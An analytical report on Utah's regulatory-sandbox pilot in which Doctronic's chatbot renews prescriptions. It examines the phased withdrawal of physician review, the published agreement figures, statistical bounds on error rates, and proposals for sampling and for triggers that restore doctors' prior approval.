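Since January 2026, patients in Utah have been able to renew prescriptions through Doctronic, a company that runs a medical chatbot. Normally only licensed professionals may prescribe, but Utah's "regulatory sandbox" lets officials waive laws for companies that want to test AI products. The state's contract with Doctronic removes the need for doctors' prior approval in stages. Developers who train robots on corrections face a similar decision about when the operator can stop watching. The contract, some of the results and the doctors' objections are public, so outsiders can check how much evidence supports each stage.

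### From the pill bottle to the pharmacy

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the procedure. The parties signed it in October 2025, despite the word "Draft" in its title. A patient proves their identity through an outside verification company, then photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software reads the drug and dose from the picture and checks that the name matches. It also looks up the patient in Surescripts, a network for electronic prescription records. If it finds a more recent prescription with a different dose or schedule, it escalates the case to a clinician.

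The chatbot then asks what the drug is for, whether it works and whether it has caused side effects. It also asks about allergies, symptoms, recent illnesses, blood tests and anything else the patient takes. If clinical guidelines support a renewal, the system sends it to the patient's pharmacy, marked as the work of an AI. The fee is $4, according to Medical Economics (2026).

Doctronic may renew a drug for 30, 60 or 90 days, but only if a licensed professional has prescribed it before. It may not start a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew controlled substances, such as opioids. The signed list has 192 drugs, including vitamin E and blood thinners such as apixaban. A patient may have only a limited number of renewals before seeing a clinician.

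The system must escalate a case that falls outside the guidelines, contains conflicting information or suggests that the drug is causing complications. Patients can ask for a doctor at any point, and pharmacists can send any renewal back to one of Doctronic's doctors. These triggers are fairly general, and the agreement sets no confidence threshold like those used to sort mammograms.

### Three phases and no pass mark

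The agreement withdraws physician review in three phases:

1. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
2. For the next 1,000 patients, physicians review every decision afterwards.
3. From then on, physicians review 5 to 10 per cent of renewals each month, and the company analyses escalated cases every quarter.

In this report's terms, renewals are supervised decisions in the first phase. They are autonomous from the second phase on, because the patient can then collect the drug before a doctor has looked at the case.

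Accounts differ on what the 250 refers to. Medical Economics and Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) describe it as 250 decisions in each class of drug. The signed agreement refers to the first 250 patients "processed through the system" and doesn't mention classes, and *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) gives the same total. The state can amend the protocol in writing, so a later change could explain the per-class count. The drug list has nine classes, so a separate count for each would require 2,250 patients, not 250, before every class had left the first phase.

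The agreement also lists "benchmarks" for each phase. In the first phase these are the share of eligible requests that the AI approves, how often physicians agree with it and how often the prescription reaches the pharmacy. The agreement sets no minimum for any of them, so as written, a system that physicians agreed with 70 per cent of the time could complete the first phase as easily as one they agreed with 99 per cent of the time.

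Officials say they would not let that happen. In its reply to the state's medical licensing board, the Utah Department of Commerce (2026) wrote that Doctronic must demonstrate consistent safety before the second phase begins. Graduation requires a standard set in advance, but so far Utah has set only a number of patients, and nobody has published what would count as consistent safety. The decision is therefore left to officials' judgment.

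It is also unclear how many cases will be reviewed in the second phase. The agreement requires physicians to review every case, but Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will check a 10 per cent sample. The same article, from about August 2026, reports that the pilot was still in its first phase seven months after launch. *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reports that in July the company expected to move to fully automated renewals soon.

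### What the reviewing physicians found

In May the state published results from the first five months, based on reviews by Doctronic's own physicians. The AI recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases and escalated the other 28 per cent. Reports say physicians agreed with either 91 or 97 per cent of the recommended renewals, and Fierce Healthcare explains what each figure measures.

Of every 100 renewals the AI recommended, the first physician approved 91 and asked for more information on nine. A second physician reviewed those nine and found about six acceptable. The 97 per cent figure is the share that at least one of the two physicians approved.

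The higher figure favours the AI because only the cases the first physicians questioned had a second reading. Suppose the second physicians had reviewed all 100 cases and also questioned nine. They shared about three of the first physicians' objections, so the other six would have come from the 91 cases they never saw. Both physicians would then have approved only 85 of the 100. The same reviews could therefore support a figure of 85, 91 or 97 per cent, depending on how the state treats disagreement between doctors.

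Doctors also disagree about renewals when no AI is involved, so the result should be compared with how often they agree with each other. Fierce Healthcare says the result reflects "expected inter-reviewer disagreement", but gives no rate of agreement between doctors on ordinary renewals. The reviewers also judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about something important, it and both physicians could agree on the wrong answer.

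The escalated cases suggest that the system was cautious. Physicians agreed with 69 per cent of its clinical escalations and called the other 31 per cent "overly cautious". The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Zach Boyd, who heads the state's AI office, also considers the system cautious.

The Utah Investigative Journalism Project later obtained figures that Doctronic had reported to the state for January to September, and the radio station KUER published them on 22 October. According to Nonalgorithmic's summary, patients made 2,317 requests and the AI completed fewer than 600, or at most about 26 per cent, far below the 72 per cent in the May results. The two percentages probably have different denominators, since a request can fail because a photograph is unreadable, a drug is not on the list or the patient gives up, but the published numbers are not enough to confirm this.

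In 13 of the renewals that physicians reviewed, both physicians disagreed with the AI about safety concerns. If these were among the 600 or so completed renewals, the rate was at least 2.2 per cent. Thirteen would be 3 per cent of about 430 renewals, so these disagreements and the company's figure of 97 per cent agreement may well describe the same results.

A safety flag does not mean that a patient was harmed, and the company reports no adverse events. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page for the pilot, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, reported no serious safety incidents about three months in. Doctronic itself had rated its disagreements with clinicians as "minor-to-moderate risk" at worst, and in November the state was still checking the company's results with the help of ten volunteer clinicians.

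### How much 250 good cases can prove

Even if the first phase ends with no serious error in 250 cases, the true error rate could be above zero. A system that averages one serious error per 500 cases will usually get through 250 without one.

If the chance of a serious error is p in each case, the chance of seeing none in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would occur only 5 per cent of the time:

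(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For more than about 30 cases this is close to 3/n, a shortcut that statisticians call the rule of three.

| Cases reviewed with no serious error | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 7 | 35% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 250 | 1.2% |
| 350 | 0.85% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% |

If physicians found no serious errors in the first phase, the true rate could therefore still be as high as one in 84 renewals. If they also found none in the second phase, this upper bound would fall to about one in 420, provided they reviewed all 1,000 cases. If they reviewed only a tenth, as Fierce Healthcare describes, the two phases would yield 350 reviews in total and the bound would be more than three times as high.

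If Utah wanted 95 per cent confidence that serious errors occur in fewer than 1 per cent of renewals, it would need 299 cases without one, so 250 patients would be too few even if none had a serious error. One error would raise the requirement to about 470 cases, and two to about 630. If the state applied the same standard to safety flags, Doctronic would currently fail, because 13 flags in 600 renewals give an upper bound of about 3.4 per cent on the flag rate.

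One per cent may be the wrong standard, since nobody has published how often two physicians would raise a safety concern about renewals written by doctors. The state could find out by mixing some of those renewals into the cases reviewers see, without telling them which came from the AI. If doctors' renewals drew safety flags 4 per cent of the time, a rate of 2 or 3 per cent for the AI would be a reason to proceed.

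The upper bound also holds only if reviewers notice every serious error. If they notice half, finding none in 250 cases gives a bound of about 2.4 per cent. Physicians who approve nine renewals in ten could become as inattentive as the testers who approved dangerous commands from coding agents. The state could measure how often physicians miss errors by planting a few renewals with known faults.

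### One error rate for 190 drugs

An average over the whole list is a poor guide to any single drug. If the first 250 patients were spread evenly over the 192 drugs, each drug would have one or two patients. After both phases, each would have six or seven. Even with no errors in seven cases, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on a drug's error rate would be 35 per cent.

In practice, a few common drugs will account for much of the total, and the rarer ones may have no reviews at all. Suppose a blood thinner makes up 1 per cent of renewals, and the software makes a dangerous error in one in ten of those renewals but no serious errors with any other drug. Dangerous errors would then occur in 0.1 per cent of all renewals. There is about a 78 per cent chance that the first 250 cases would include none, and a 29 per cent chance that the first 1,250 would include none. The blood thinner could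 therefore move to a stage with less physician review because the software had performed well on other drugs.

Testing every drug separately is impractical. A bound of 1 per cent would take 299 clean cases per drug, or about 57,000 in total. The AI completed fewer than 600 renewals in nine months, so at that pace the test would take more than 70 years.

Grouping the drugs is a reasonable compromise, but the nine classes on Utah's list are based more on body part and type of illness than on danger. "Inflammation/Pain" includes both hay fever tablets and hydroxychloroquine, a drug for lupus. Grouping drugs by how a renewal can go wrong would make more sense. One group could hold drugs that may cause sudden serious harm, such as blood thinners, another those that need regular blood tests, and a third those with few risks. Three groups would need about 900 clean cases in total for a bound of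 1 per cent on each. At the current pace, that would take a little over a year if cases were split evenly among the groups, and the low-risk group could move to the next stage first.

The state's later pilots are narrower. The Utah Department of Commerce contrasts Doctronic's broad agreement with one for Legion Health, which covers only psychiatric care. KLIF's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026) reports that in October Utah also authorised an AI system to write first-time prescriptions for acne, with a doctor reviewing every case. A few hundred reviews of acne treatments would provide much more evidence about each drug than the same number spread across the drugs on Doctronic's list.

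### The licensing board and the missing records

Utah's medical licensing board learned about the pilot only after it had started. Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic AI* reports that in April the board asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. In its letter, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that every renewal needs a new clinical decision. A doctor may need to adjust the dose or check for new drug interactions, and a patient who keeps renewing without an assessment may stay on an outdated treatment for years. The board's chair, Alan Smith, has noted that the list includes blood thinners, which become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer. He told the Associated Press that when he sees patients after six months, their medical history or situation has often changed.

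The state kept the pilot running. It replied that physicians approve every renewal in the first phase and that any disagreement with the AI goes through a further risk assessment. Several medical professionals had also reviewed the plan before launch, according to KPCW's *Medical licensing board calls for suspension of Utah pilot program* (2026), and officials promised to work with the board from then on. They have since set up a joint working group. The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internal medicine doctors, asked the board in June to press for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight.

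The state's answer deals with the first phase, when a doctor still reviews each case. The board's concern applies mostly to the later phases. A more specific version of that concern appeared in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in August. Jaiswal and three colleagues wrote that public documents do not show that the system has access to laboratory results or physicians' notes, and that "rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see" (quoted in Nonalgorithmic).

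Spironolactone, a heart drug on Doctronic's list, shows how this could happen. It can raise blood potassium, so doctors order regular tests. Suppose a patient's test in May showed too much potassium, but nobody told her. The chatbot asks whether she has had her blood test, she truthfully answers yes, and nothing in the conversation conflicts with a renewal. The system would not escalate the case, even with a stricter threshold. A physician who reviewed the same conversation would probably approve the renewal too.

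This missing fact is like the broken leg in Meehl's example, except that the person who can override the decision doesn't know it either. The patient's regular doctor may know, but the agreement does not require Doctronic to tell that doctor about a renewal. An automatic message would be an easy way to give that doctor a chance to object.

In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered whether Doctronic should need access to the health records of the patient's usual clinic. It acknowledges the advantages of access but compares them with the information US clinicians ordinarily have when they renew a prescription. This comparison is fair, because the pilot should not have to meet a standard that human prescribers routinely miss. Doctronic's proposal also notes that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient.

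But that comparison depends on which clinician the patient would otherwise use. An urgent care doctor who has never met her may have no more information than the chatbot, while her family doctor can open her file and see the potassium result, even if some doctors renew without looking. A missing laboratory record hardly matters for hay fever tablets, but for drugs that need blood tests, Jaiswal and colleagues have the stronger argument. The state should require access to recent results before allowing those drugs to be renewed without a doctor's approval.

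The state could also measure how much the missing records matter. For a random sample of renewals, it could obtain the patient's full file, with consent, and ask a physician who has not seen the AI's answer to decide from the file. If the full file changed 1 decision in 300, the state could reasonably let most renewals proceed without it. If it changed 1 in 20, agreement between the AI and physicians who read only its conversations would be little evidence that the AI's decisions were right.

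Suspending the pilot could also harm patients, because a late or missed renewal can be harmful too. According to Doctronic's proposal, all but five of Utah's counties have a shortage of primary care doctors in at least some areas, and people who run out of a drug often stop taking it. But the pilot has not yet been shown to prevent late or missed renewals. The state's status page reported no robust evidence of benefits, because the state planned to measure most of them in later phases.

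### Sampling after approval ends

In the third phase, physicians will review 5 to 10 per cent of renewals each month. How much they learn depends on the number of cases they review and hardly at all on the percentage. If there are 1,000 renewals a month and 1 per cent contain a serious error, ten patients a month receive a wrong renewal. A 5 per cent sample has about a 40 per cent chance of including at least one of these errors, and a 10 per cent sample has a 63 per cent chance.

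The pilot is much smaller than that. It completed fewer than 600 renewals in nine months, or fewer than 67 a month, so each monthly sample would contain between three and seven cases. If 1 per cent of renewals contained an error, a sample of seven would have only about a 7 per cent chance of including one. A whole year's sample would be 80 cases at most.

A fixed number of reviews would work better, such as 100 randomly chosen cases every quarter from each of the three risk groups. At today's volume, doctors would still review every case, which is appropriate while the evidence is so thin. If the service grew to 10,000 renewals a month, the same 300 reviews a quarter would cover only 1 per cent of renewals but would still provide as much information about each group.

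Reviews of old conversations won't reveal what happened to the patient. The agreement requires Doctronic to report any adverse outcome it learns of, but a patient who has a bleed may go to a hospital that doesn't know about the company. Linking renewals to hospital records, as Grimon and Mills did for children in Colorado, would catch more of these cases.

The reviewers' independence will matter more in this phase, when they see so few cases. In March, Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* noted that there were no plans for an independent evaluation after deployment. The state has since moved toward one, announcing outside evaluators in October along with its new health pilots (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*).

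### When doctors should resume prior approval

The state can end the agreement at any time and for any reason. It can also require additional safeguards, which would presumably let it restore prior approval for a single drug. But the agreement has no trigger for doing so. Without one, officials would have to choose under pressure between shutting down the whole service and leaving a suspect drug on the list.

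The simplest trigger for restoring prior approval is a limit on errors in the quarterly sample. Suppose the state accepts safety flags on 1 per cent of renewals in a group and reviews 100 of them each quarter. If it restored prior approval after four or more flags, a group that still met the standard would trigger the rule by chance about 2 per cent of the time, and a group whose rate had risen to 5 per cent would trigger it 74 per cent of the time. If three flags were enough, these figures would be 8 and 88 per cent. A needless return to prior approval takes up physicians' time and delays some patients, while a missed problem exposes patients to harm for another three months. One sensible compromise is to review another 100 cases immediately after three flags and restore prior approval after four.

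If a patient is seriously harmed, the state should act before the next quarterly count. For example, one confirmed case of the software renewing a blood thinner for a patient with a bleeding ulcer should be enough to put all blood thinners back under prior approval until the cause is known. One case does not prove that the error rate is high, but the pause is brief and renewals of other drugs can continue as before.

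Software changes are another reason, because physicians' earlier reviews apply only to the version they examined. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more of the cases that physicians thought it escalated too cautiously. Those could amount to as many as nine in every 100 requests (31 per cent of 28). The earlier version flagged a possible problem in each of them, so they are probably riskier than the average renewal. The company could run the new version on stored requests and have physicians review every case in which its decision differs from the old one. For a while, only renewals on which the two versions differ would need a physician's prior approval.

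Drugs added to the list later should start under supervision for the same reason. The company hopes to add some injectable drugs, which it first left off for safety, and a good record with tablets would be weak evidence of how well the system handles injectables. Doctors should also resume their reviews when a new safety warning is issued for a drug already on the list, at least until the company has updated its rules.

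Pharmacists may notice trouble before any sample reveals it, because they see which renewals came from the AI and may know what else the patient takes. The second phase will track how often they send a renewal back. A sudden rise for one drug would justify reviewing that drug. A low rate would be weak evidence of safety, since a busy pharmacist may fill a prescription without questioning it.

Prior approval also requires enough doctors to review the renewals. If Doctronic handled 10,000 renewals a month and the state put a tenth of them back under supervision, doctors would have to review 1,000 extra cases a month at short notice. A patient who runs out of a blood thinner while waiting could have a stroke. The state should therefore require the company to keep doctors available for these reviews, and to test the arrangement before the third phase begins.
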